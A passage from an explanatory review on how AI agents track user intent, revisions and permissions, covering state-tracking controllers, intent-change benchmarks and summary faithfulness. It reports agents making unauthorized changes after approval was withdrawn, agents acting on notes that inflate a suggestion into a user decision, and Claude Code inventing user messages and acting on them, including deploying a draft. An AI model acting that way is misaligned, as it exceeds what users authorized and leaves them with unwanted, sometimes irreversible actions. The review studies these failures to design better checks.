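The researchers found failures at more than one of these points. One model left out 687 details that its queries should have contained. In 230 cases, its internal activity gave little sign that the slot was active. In 38, the slot was active but the model favored a wrong value. In another 197, the slot was active and the model didn't favor a wrong value, but it still left out the detail. The remaining 222 were unclear. When the researchers supplied only the missing slot's name, the model filled in the right value in 93% of the 197 cases but only 13% of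 the 38.

Telling an agent to reread the conversation may therefore not be enough. A check that compares the proposed call with a correct, up-to-date record could catch all three kinds of failure, because it would detect a missing or outdated day whatever the cause. But a language model that builds the record from the same conversation also has to select the current value, and it can make the same mistake.

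#### A controller that edits the action

Dokme and Heck used their findings to build a controller that corrects a model's query before it runs. It works as follows:

1. The model writes its query as usual.
2. A linear classifier estimates the probability that each slot is active. If a slot is missing from the query and its probability is above 0.70, the controller proposes to add it. If a slot is in the query and its probability is below 0.50, the controller proposes to remove it.
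3. For a slot it adds, the controller takes the value from the user's latest explicit statement. It replaces an existing value only if the user later gave a different one and signaled a change.
4. It won't remove a detail that the user's words still support, and it rejects any edit that would make the query invalid.

The researchers tested the controller on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 new MultiWOZ tasks for each. They compared it with two ways of writing a full belief state before each query:

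| Method | Exactly correct queries | Correct drafts kept correct | Incorrect drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Same model writes the full state, with ten examples | 39.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
| Separately trained tracker writes the full state | 54.9% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| Controller | 62.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |

The controller raised the share of exact queries from 31.8% to 62.1%. Task success rose less, from 27.2% to 37.1%. A version that received the correct state reached only 42.3%, so many failures had causes other than errors in the state.

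The second row shows a risk for permission checks. When a model rewrote the whole record before acting, almost half of its correct drafts became wrong. Stronger models would presumably make fewer of these errors, but each full rewrite is another chance to lose correct information. Updating only what the user has changed avoids much of this risk.

The controller is not a permission check, and Dokme and Heck say it isn't a safety mechanism for high-stakes use. It restored only 13% of the omitted details for which the model favored a wrong value. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide. It reads only the user's messages, so it couldn't determine what a user was responding to with "looks good."

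### Does confidence match accuracy?

A tracker that sometimes makes mistakes is much more useful if it can signal when it is unsure, because the system could then ask the user. This only works if the tracker's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the values it assigns a 90% probability are correct.

*Knowing What You Know* combined several trackers and reported the best calibration of any belief tracker at the time, along with the best accuracy among those it compared. It also mentions a real conversation in which the tracker's top guess was wrong, but the system still replied sensibly because the tracker had assigned some probability to the true state. A tracker that keeps only its best guess, as most language-model trackers do, loses this information.

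Language models can report their own confidence in words, or a system can calculate it from the probabilities of the words they generate. *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking* (2024) cites earlier work which found that stated confidence is typically better calibrated. Even so, Lin and colleagues warn that models sometimes confidently fill a slot with a value the user never gave, to complete the record. This mistake is especially serious in a permission check, because a high confidence score would let the call through without asking the user.

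Dokme and Heck's controller shows that a confidence estimate can still help identify which edits are safe. With stricter thresholds, the controller acted only when the classifier's confidence was high, and it kept 99.5% of correct drafts but repaired only 27% of incorrect ones. With a cutoff of 0.50 for every decision, it kept 92% and repaired 42%. But these estimates concern slots such as area and price, and a classifier that is well calibrated on those may be badly calibrated on whether a user has lifted a restriction.

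### From slots to permissions

A joint score of 52% doesn't mean that a permission check would be wrong 48% of the time. Many slot errors would never affect permission, such as recording the wrong part of town for a restaurant that the user has already chosen by name. For the rest, the consequences depend on the kind of error:

| Error in Maya's record | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The day is missing | The check permits a booking for any day |
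| The day is still Thursday | The check permits a Thursday booking and blocks a Friday one |
| The record includes a cuisine that Maya never mentioned | The check blocks restaurants she would accept |

All three score zero on joint goal accuracy. To estimate wrongful permits, researchers would have to count missing and outdated limits separately and weight each error by the harm it could do.

Automatic checks on the record can't catch all of these errors. In ReacTOD, a program tests each update for problems such as an unknown slot or a badly formatted time and returns failed updates to the model, which corrected 93.1% of the errors the program intercepted. However, if a user changed the day from Thursday to Friday, this sort of test would still accept "Thursday" because it is well formed.

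The datasets are also easier than real delegation. Their conversations are short, averaging about seven exchanges in MultiWOZ and about ten in Schema-Guided, by Teng and colleagues' counts. The users generally cooperate, and the slots are known in advance. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) argues that dialogue state tracking wasn't designed for the open-ended objects and changing constraints that agents with tools have to handle. Newer benchmarks are closer to that setting, such as *ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), which is built around several goals at once.

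More important, the slots describe what the user wants and almost never what the user forbids. A model could therefore get a perfect score on MultiWOZ while ignoring every instruction like "book nothing until I say so". A designer could add a slot for such instructions, and some evidence suggests this would help. When Hegde and colleagues gave a small model the name of each slot and asked only for its value, it found 78% of the correct values, compared with 53% when it also had to produce the names. Dokme and Heck's models also improved when given the name of a missing slot. A fixed field such as "actions that need the user's approval" would at least make the model look for an answer every turn. But neither study tested such a field, and a restriction can be harder to interpret than a date.

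The Schema-Guided dataset does include a simple form of consent. Before a transaction, the system reads back the details, and the user confirms or declines. PyTOD represents this confirmation as a separate command, so choosing a restaurant and agreeing to book it are different events. In an example from Coca and colleagues, the agent proposes a table for two at 7 p.m., and the user replies "Hmmm...". The tracker records a pause, and the booking waits until the user writes "Let's go for it!" With a rule like this, Maya's "looks good" could select the restaurant without authorizing the deposit. But the rule applies to every transaction, whatever the user has said, so it isn't evidence that a tracker could remember a condition Maya set herself, such as paying a deposit only if it is refundable.

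## What happens when the user changes their mind?

When Maya moves her dinner from Thursday to Friday, the record of what she wants has to change in one place and stay the same everywhere else. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, treat a user's wishes as a set of goals, G, and define three ways to edit it:

- Add(g): Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ ∪ {g}
- Delete(g): Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ \ {g}
- Replace(g, g′): Gₜ₊₁ = (Gₜ \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

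Gₜ is the set before the edit and Gₜ₊₁ is the set after it. The symbol ∪ adds a goal to the set, and \ removes one.

Maya's opening request gives the set {book a restaurant, twelve people, Thursday}. At turn 6 she adds two goals, to stay under $900 and to book nothing until she says so. Turn 15 is Replace(Thursday, Friday), which leaves {book a restaurant, twelve people, Friday, under $900, book nothing until Maya says so}. Updating the set is easy once the system has identified her edit, but people don't label their edits. "Friday might be easier" could be a replacement, or Maya could be thinking aloud.

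An edit can also affect things outside the set. By turn 15 the agent may have a shortlist of restaurants with a free table on Thursday. The edit makes the shortlist useless, but what the agent learned about prices and room sizes still holds. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) reports that current agents either start again from scratch or carry on answering a question the user has abandoned. On one benchmark, 43% of the work of starting again after a typical revision went into reproducing results that were still valid.

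Zhang and colleagues use the term intent drift for cases in which wishes the user has withdrawn or replaced still influence what the agent does. This differs from authorization drift, in which the agent does something the user never allowed.

### Disclosure, revision and switching

Users often say something new without having changed their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separate three kinds of change:

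| Change | What the user does | Maya's dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Mentions a detail that was true all along | She gives her $900 limit |
| Revision | Changes a detail she has already given | She moves the dinner to Friday |
| Switch | Moves to a related task, keeping some details | She asks the agent to write the invitations |

Disclosure fills a gap in the task record, while revision makes part of it false. After a switch, the system has to decide which of the old limits still apply. Maya's $900 was for the dinner, so it probably doesn't cover printing invitations, but the number of guests carries over. Tack and colleagues have no separate category for withdrawing a wish without replacing it, which is how a user would normally revoke a permission.

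### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Models can perform much worse when a user reveals instructions gradually, even if the user never changes their mind. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and calling tools into short pieces. One was a math problem about how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then explains in later messages that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model played the user, revealing at most one piece per turn and never taking anything back.

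The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. On the tool-calling tasks, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7% to 62.9%. When all the pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times, which let them separate ability from consistency:

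aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but not on every run, and the gap between a good run and a bad run of the same task averaged about 50 percentage points. Two GPT-4o models still had a gap of about 30 points when their randomness was set to its minimum. A developer who tries a permission check once on a long conversation and gets the right answer therefore has very little evidence that the check will be right the next time.

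The researchers identified several habits behind the losses. Models answered too early, filled in missing details with guesses, and built on those answers. Their long replies introduced further assumptions. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, so they may give too little weight to a restriction like Maya's that comes in the middle.

### Adding revisions and switches

Tack and colleagues start with a task that has a known answer, then write the conversation that leads up to it. If the original task concerns Brooklyn, for example, the simulated user might ask about New York first. The user always returns to the original task in the last message, so the researchers can still grade the result with that task's existing test.

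In the main experiment, each conversation contained two disclosures, two revisions and two switches. These are the scores for GPT 5.5:

| Task | Complete request | After six changes |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| Web research | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Fixing software | 86.0% | 80.0% |

There were only 50 software tasks, so the drop in the last row amounts to three tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost one software task and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none. Three other models solved none of the software tasks after the changes, but Tack and colleagues found that several agents had run out of allowed tool calls, so a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean the model misunderstood the user.

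Revisions alone reduced accuracy only a little. GPT 5.5 scored 97.0% on math after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches. When asked to state what the user currently wanted, GPT 5.1 was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches. A good model should therefore handle a single move from Thursday to Friday. However, most of the simulated users announced their revisions with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that," while a real user might write only that her sister can't do Thursday.

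Scores fell because the user made more changes, not because the conversation got longer. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on math after three changes in four turns. Repeating earlier messages to stretch the conversation to seven turns made no real difference (87.5%), but replacing the repeats with three more changes lowered the score to 82.0%.

### Wishes that the agent has to discard

IntentFlux, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, includes more information that the agent must discard. For some details, the user first gives a plausible alternative and later replaces it. The user also adds requirements and then withdraws them. The researchers included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade, so following it counts as a mistake. At the end, the user asks for the answer without restating the request.

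The following table gives the share of 125 tasks for which each model earned full marks:

| Model | Complete request | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 24% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% | 37% | 38% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 32% | 26% |
| GLM 5.2 | 58% | 37% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 26% | 22% |
| HY3 | 59% | 33% | 30% | 20% |
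| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 31% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59% | 29% | 24% | 23% |

The first column looks low partly because 42 of the tasks ask for summaries or descriptions of data, which get partial credit. Gemini never earned full marks on any of them. All eight models scored 34 to 45 points lower in the hard conversations than with the complete request.

Hard conversations are also much longer, averaging 37 turns compared with 13 for easy ones in a larger set that Zhang and colleagues built in the same way. But length alone doesn't explain the losses. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B the complete request in the first message and followed it with messages that changed nothing. Counting partial credit, the model scored .734, close to the .778 it scored with a single message. It scored .469 in conversations with the same number of turns in which the user's wishes changed.

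This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revisions, though, because the control conversations revealed everything at the start. Part of the difference could come from gradual disclosure, as in the experiment by Laban and colleagues. Math was an exception, since the score fell from .952 to .667 whether or not the user's wishes changed. The researchers also don't say which difficulty level the .469 belongs to.

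The results for tool calls are mixed. In the same test, Qwen's score on these tasks fell from .952 when the user sent a single message to .667 when the user's wishes changed. But in the larger set, Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better on tool calls in hard conversations (.705) than in easy ones (.657), while its scores on code and math fell sharply. When agents got a replacement wrong in a tool call, they often put the new value in the wrong place. For example, Maya's agent might move her reminder to Friday and leave the dinner on Thursday.

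Differences between the tests may explain why revisions lowered GPT 5.5's math score by only two points while IntentFlux produced such large losses. IntentFlux combines replacements with withdrawals and gradual disclosure, and spreads them over many more turns. The models and most of the tasks differ too. Ordinary conversations probably contain fewer reversals than the hard conversations in IntentFlux, but real users announce their reversals less clearly than the simulated users in Tack and colleagues' study.

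### Giving the agent an up-to-date record

A natural remedy is to work out what the user currently wants before the agent acts. StateForge, a system by Zhang and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. After each user message, a tracker model updates a list of the requirements that still apply.
2. If the user has withdrawn or replaced a requirement, the tracker removes it along with any conclusions that depended on it, such as Maya's shortlist for Thursday.
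3. The system inserts the updated list just before the user's newest message. The agent still has the whole conversation as well.
4. A final check compares the format of the answer with what the user asked for, and can make the agent try again.

The researchers tested StateForge with Qwen3.5-122B on conversations of medium difficulty. They also tried giving the model the true final list, which they knew because they had designed the conversations:

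| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | .367 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | .467 |
| The conversation and the true list | .549 |
| Only the final request, in one message | .778 |

StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss. Even the true list, which stated exactly what the user wanted, recovered less than half. The model's context still contained every withdrawn wish and all the model's earlier answers, and research on dialogue state tracking has shown that replaced values can keep influencing a model after a correction.

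In two other experiments, repeating the user's request also improved scores, but not to the level reached with a complete request. When Tack and colleagues restated the user's current request in full at every turn, GPT 5.5's score on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single complete request. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, a final message that repeated everything raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% for the complete instruction.

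An agent can therefore have a perfect task record and still not act on it. If the record serves only as a reminder, Maya's agent could read "Friday" in the record and still try to book Thursday. A separate permission check could stop this if the record is right and the check examines the date.

The record may not need to be a structured list. In a repeat of the experiment, StateForge scored .428 and a plain recap that used a similar amount of computation scored .441, a difference well within the margin of error. A structured list still has an advantage for permission checks, because ordinary code can compare a tool call with it. Maintaining the list doesn't seem to require a large model. A tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion, although trackers with 2 and 4 billion did much worse.

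Newer models also have difficulty with changing requests. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 181 web tasks in which the user added or changed requirements along the way. Depending on the model, agents met every requirement in 28% to 43% of tasks. These tasks are hard in themselves, so the changes don't account for all the failures. Giving requirements gradually doesn't always hurt, at least in web browsing. On 30 tasks where the user only added requirements, agents did better than when they had the complete request at the start in 32% of comparisons, worse in 28% and the same in the rest.

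Rewriting all the instructions so far as one current request raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's average score from .647 to .718. Starting again in a fresh browser lowered it to .586 because the agent lost useful progress. In one case, an agent correctly worked out that the user's latest condition made a cheaper option acceptable, but still chose a more expensive one.

### Unreliable models or unclear users?

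Laban and colleagues blame the models for these losses, because models guess too early and don't recover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that guessing is reasonable when developers have trained a model to be helpful and the user has left things out. In their view, the model fills the gaps with what an average user would want, and this particular user wants something else. They divide the problem into two parts:

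P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

C is the conversation, R is the response, and the sum runs over every intent I that the user might have. P(I | C) is the probability the model gives to each intent, and P(R | I) describes how it responds once the intent is settled. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the failure to how the model infers intent.

To test this, they added a second model, a mediator, that reads the conversation and writes one complete request for the assistant to answer. On four of the tasks from the earlier experiment, GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% with complete instructions, 48.5% with instructions in pieces, and 72.6% with the mediator. With the older GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised the score from 53.6% to 73.9%, whereas a summary of the conversation raised it only to 54.7% and a memory system to 56.5%. The model evidently needed the facts put together into a request, not just made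 available.

These results show that models can do much better on the same conversations, but not that users had left out essential information. In this test, the pieces add up to the complete instruction. The mediator's rules, which a model had drawn from a few example tasks, were also fairly general. One was to use only details the user had provided and ignore the assistant's replies. This rule would help just as much if the real problem were a model building on its own bad guesses, as Laban and colleagues believe. Their evidence is also incomplete, because measuring how much the scores vary doesn't show whether the variation comes from careless reasoning or from different guesses about an unclear request.

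In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of the model's own replies more directly. They took finished conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged," and had the model answer the user's last message again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised scores by an average of only .027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

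Still, single bad replies early on seem to be a cause of failure in some conversations, though they are irrelevant in many others. The researchers took 237 conversations where a model had done worse than it did with a complete request, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model continue from there. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of that gain could be luck, since the model got several new attempts, but a check with one of the models found that replacing a reply helped more than simply trying again.

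The cause can also lie outside the conversation model. In systems that search for documents, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) attributes part of the loss to the wording of the split request, which changes what the search finds.

Neither explanation accounts for all the evidence, but a permission check can take the same precaution under either. Liu and colleagues observe that models often treat a user's next message as confirmation of whatever the model has just assumed. Suppose the agent tells Maya it will use her company card, and she replies that she'd like somewhere quiet. She hasn't agreed to use the card, so the task record should mark it as the agent's assumption until she confirms it.

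### Why a stale permission is worse than a stale preference

These benchmarks measure whether the agent finished the task correctly, so their scores don't show how often it wrongly permits an action. A wrong answer to a math problem, for example, isn't an unauthorized action. DynaRev lets users change only preferences, such as color or price. The users are also simulated, and Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than theirs because their simulated users always eventually supplied everything the model needed.

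When an agent misses that a user has withdrawn permission, the mistake can be harder to spot than a missed change of preference. Suppose Maya writes "yes, book it and pay the deposit," and a moment later adds "hold off, my boss may want to host." If the agent had missed her change of day, anyone who compared the booking with her request could see that the evening was wrong. If it misses "hold off," the restaurant, day and amount all match what she asked for, even though she no longer consents to the booking. She may also be unable to get the $200 back.

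*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, warns that a stored permission can outlast the user's consent and that usually no mechanism detects this.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested what agents do when an approval stops being valid while they work. An agent read that it had approval and prepared a change, but before it finished, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. If nobody told the agent, the GPT model made an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet in 30. With a notice, GPT made an unauthorized change in one run and Claude Sonnet in none. Weaker models responded to the notice less reliably, and Gemma still made ten unauthorized changes.

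The agents could not have discovered some of the withdrawals by themselves, so the first figures don't measure carelessness. But in another version of the experiment, they had a tool for checking whether the approval was still valid. GPT used it after the approval changed in 34 of 36 runs and made two unauthorized changes. Sonnet used it in 12 runs and made 22 unauthorized changes. Strong agents seem to respect a withdrawal they learn about just before acting, but they don't reliably look for one. The experiment didn't test whether they would remember a withdrawal from many turns earlier.

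Ordinary scoring can hide the problem. Santos-Grueiro added withdrawals of approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents. Four of the five models tested made the unauthorized change every time, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final contents of the database.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check authorization at the moment an action takes effect. The approval must still be in force, it must cover this exact action, and the facts behind it must still hold. The last condition matters even if the user never withdraws the approval. If Maya approves a $200 deposit for a table on Thursday and then moves the dinner to Friday without mentioning the deposit, her approval is for a table she no longer wants. The system should remove that permission when it changes the day, and a deposit for Friday needs new approval.

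## Do models add things the user never said when they summarize a conversation?

Besides permissions that the user has withdrawn, a task record can contain permissions that the user never gave, because the model writing the record added them. A task record is a kind of summary, and a summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it. A faithful summary can still be incomplete, as when "Maya wants a dinner for twelve on Friday" leaves out her instruction to book nothing yet.

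Four kinds of error can give a record content that the user never supplied:

- Invention: nothing in the conversation suggests the statement.
- Inference stated as fact: the statement is plausible, but nobody made it.
- Misattribution: the record assigns one speaker's words to another.
- Lost certainty: something tentative becomes definite.

Suppose that Maya's agent mentioned the $200 deposit only in passing, and that she once wrote that she might use her company card. Each of these summaries would then contain an error:

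| Error | Faulty summary | Effect on the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Maya wants a vegetarian menu." | Narrows it, because the check may block restaurants she would accept |
| Inference stated as fact | "Maya has agreed to the deposit." | Widens it, because the agent may now pay |
| Misattribution | "Maya suggested paying a deposit to hold the table." | Widens it, because the payment looks like her own idea |
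| Lost certainty | "Maya is paying with her company card." | Widens it, because the agent may charge a card she hasn't chosen |

The effect of an error depends on its content, not its type. An invented "Maya said to go ahead" would widen the agent's authority more than anything in the table. A summary that drops the user's uncertainty is also easy to overlook, because it gets the topic right. *SaliMory* (2026), which describes a memory system for conversational agents, gives the example of a user who is thinking about getting a dog but is recorded as owning one.

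### How researchers measure faithfulness

The most direct method is to have people check the summary against the conversation and mark the errors. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, hired two linguists to mark the shortest stretches of a summary that misrepresented the conversation or had no support in it. Their markings agreed with an F1 score of about .67, so even experts often disagree about where an error is.

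Another method splits the summary into short claims and checks each one against the conversation:

faithfulness = (claims that the conversation supports) ÷ (all claims in the summary)

This takes too long for people to do at scale, so researchers usually use a language model as the judge. They then compare a sample of its verdicts with people's, often using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful items the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful items it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50% on this measure, although its ordinary accuracy would be high because most claims in most summaries are faithful.

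### Errors in summaries of conversations

Ferracane and colleagues studied how GPT-4 and a much smaller model, Alpaca, summarize short everyday conversations. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error, whereas earlier research had found errors in fewer than 5% of GPT-3's news summaries. One reason is that people leave out what they both already know, and models tend to fill it in. In one chat, Greg asks Betsy to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4 described Johnny as "their son", which is probably true, but neither of them wrote it. Such additions, which the researchers call circumstantial inference, accounted for about 38% of the two models' errors, compared with 1% for BART, an older summarization model.

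Ferracane and colleagues argue that such inferences can be reasonable and that their importance depends on the setting. Guessing a family relationship rarely matters, but inferring diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar is more serious when it goes into a doctor's notes. A record of permissions is closer to the doctor's notes. It still requires some inference, since someone has to interpret replies like "looks good". The danger is in recording an inference as if the user had stated it.

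Models sometimes add outside information when they summarize a topic that the conversation barely mentions. For *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had five models summarize particular topics from 100 interviews and city council meetings, and had professional linguists check every sentence. GPT-3.5-Turbo made the fewest errors. On main topics, 22% of its interview summaries and 11% of its meeting summaries contained at least one error. On marginal topics, the rates rose to 27% and 20%. The other four models often added information from outside the conversation when summarizing marginal topics, while GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to go off topic and occasionally reported that nobody had discussed the subject.

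A permission can easily be a minor topic in a conversation. If Maya and the agent spend twenty turns on restaurants and mention a deposit once, a model that has to state her decision about the deposit may invent one. The instructions for writing a record should therefore let the model answer "not discussed".

Those models are now old. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, tested 28 newer ones on 1,800 conversations. They used a model to split the summaries into about 1.1 million facts and check each against its conversation. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, with support for 96.4% of its facts. The table compares it with GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, and gives lengths in tokens, the word fragments that models process:

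| Conversation type | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 215 | 93.1% | 89.4% |
| Customer service | 266 | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Healthcare | 1,074 | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| Media interviews | 1,683 | 97.5% | 94.1% |
| Meetings | 10,261 | 98.2% | 95.7% |
| Screenplays | 12,868 | 97.1% | 90.9% |

GPT-5 was least faithful on the shortest conversations, so length alone doesn't seem to make a strong model invent things, at least up to the study's limit of 32,000 tokens. This conclusion doesn't extend to what the model leaves out. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results on everyday chat to its open-ended, informal style. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help. Qwen3-235B's faithfulness was 95.3% without it and 93.9% with it.

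Many summaries can contain an error even when an average of 96.4% of their facts are supported. The summaries in this study contained about 22 facts each, so if errors were independent, about 55% of the summaries (1 − 0.964²²) would contain at least one unsupported fact. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, and many of the errors would be trivial.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) studied a case closer to a task record, summaries of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, and human annotators found at least one hallucination, meaning distorted or added content, in 70.3% of them. The model is weaker than today's best, and the annotators were strict, counting even a guess at why someone had asked a question.

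Some of the errors they looked for would matter a great deal for a permission check. For example, a summary can put events in the wrong order. If Maya writes "looks good" and the agent mentions the deposit only afterward, a summary that reverses the two makes her reply look like consent to pay. Another 20.8% of the summaries presented a speaker's claim as fact, which the researchers count separately from hallucination. If Maya writes that her boss is happy for her to use the company card, the record should attribute this to Maya rather than list the boss's approval as established, because Maya may have no right to give that permission herself.

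### How reliable are automatic judges?

A company that wanted to check its task records for additions would probably use a model as the judge. Balanced accuracy varies widely between studies:

| Study | Judge | What it judged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferracane and colleagues | ChatGPT, with a prompt for each type of error | Summaries of everyday chats | 70% |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Main-topic summaries of interviews | 64% |
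| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Main-topic summaries of meetings | 75% |
| Ramnath and colleagues | GPT-5 | Summaries of chats with an assistant | 67% |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summaries of chats with an assistant | 68% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o | Single facts | 77% |
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Single facts | 87% |

The judges in the last two rows had an easier task because they checked one short fact at a time. Splitting a record into single facts before checking it may help, though the studies also used different summaries and standards. Ramnath and colleagues' judges did worst on changes of meaning, which include turning a question into a statement. GPT-5 scored 55% on these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52%, barely better than guessing, while both scored above 70% on misattribution. The researchers suspect that the models accept changes of meaning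 that the annotators didn't. The annotators' standard is better for a permission check, because a small change in wording can turn a question ("can you book it?") into an instruction ("book it").

The 87% averages DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on supported and unsupported facts, and it was probably less accurate on the unsupported ones. In the main study, it accepted about 95% of all the facts it checked, so it can't have wrongly rejected more than about 6% of the supported ones. If it performed about as well there as in the comparison with people, it must have wrongly accepted roughly 20% to 26% of the unsupported facts. A judge like this would catch most false permissions in a record, but not reliably enough to be the only safeguard.

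Two judges can also give very different results for the same material. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same 1,000 summaries. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of them, while Claude found them in 25.5%. Based on a comparison with human reviewers, the paper concludes that GPT-5.2 was too lenient. But in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 was stricter than one of the human annotators, flagging 12 claims that the annotator had accepted. A model's leniency evidently depends on the task and the instructions. *Rating Roulette* (2025) likewise found that judges' accuracy varied greatly between datasets and, for Llama 3.1, from one run to the next.

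People aren't necessarily better judges than models. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared the two in a test on 522 customer support cases, using an expert's verdicts as the standard. A judge based on GPT-4o scored higher than ordinary human annotators on almost every measure.

### When the agent's suggestion becomes the user's decision

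Misattribution is especially dangerous when a model records the agent's own proposal as the user's wish. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether models track sources when they write notes for later conversations. They wrote 350 pairs of examples from 50 customer service conversations. In one example of each pair, the user makes a statement, such as choosing an option or naming a home city. In the other, the same statement comes only from another source, such as the assistant or a tool result, and the user never accepts it.

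Seven models wrote notes on these conversations under seven sets of instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a statement more authority than its source justified, for instance by recording a suggestion as the user's decision. This happened in 17.8% of cases on average, ranging from 5.2% with GPT-5.5 to 30.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's rate was low mainly because it kept only 11.2% of these statements, and almost half of those it kept gained authority they shouldn't have had. The rates combine seven kinds of source, of which assistant suggestions are only one, so they don't show how often models record an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision.

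The researchers then gave agents a note and a later task that depended on it:

| What the agent received | Took the action without the user's authority | Took it with the user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| The bare statement | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The statement with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare statement with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |

When the note contained only the bare statement, the agents acted about equally often in both situations, because nothing in the note distinguished them. Naming the source in the sentence helped little. A separate label stating whether the note could authorize an action worked much better. In a further test, a model identified the message each note came from, and a fixed rule assigned the label based on the sender's role. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agent completed about as many legitimate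 tasks as before. It completed only 40% of them, partly because the notes often left out necessary information.

An agent can also confuse who said what while it still has the conversation. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking the agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude Code listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It took this for Dwyer's reply and published the draft. When Dwyer questioned it, the agent insisted that Dwyer had written the message.

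Other users have reported similar cases. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) cites one in which Claude asked whether to commit its progress (save it to the project's history) and treated its own question as approval. Young reported on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code sometimes made up user messages and acted on them while monitoring training runs. These anecdotes show that the confusion happens, but not how often. Dwyer blamed the software around the model for mislabeling messages, but readers reported the same problem with other interfaces and models.

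The cause matters for a permission check like Anthropic's, which reads the user's messages and ignores the agent's. If only the model misattributes the agent's text to the user, and the check takes the user's messages from a reliable log, the check will find no instruction to deploy. If the software has stored the agent's text as a user message, the check will treat "Please deploy" as a real instruction.

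Models can also make the opposite error and present a user's idea as their own. In *XYEval* (2026), agents that received bad advice from a user often did this. A record that leaves out the agent's ideas could therefore omit something the user proposed. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) shows that labeling a statement's source also changes how a model treats it. Models rarely corrected an error in their own reasoning, but corrected the identical error much more often when it was labeled as coming from a user or a tool.

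### One false clause in a good summary

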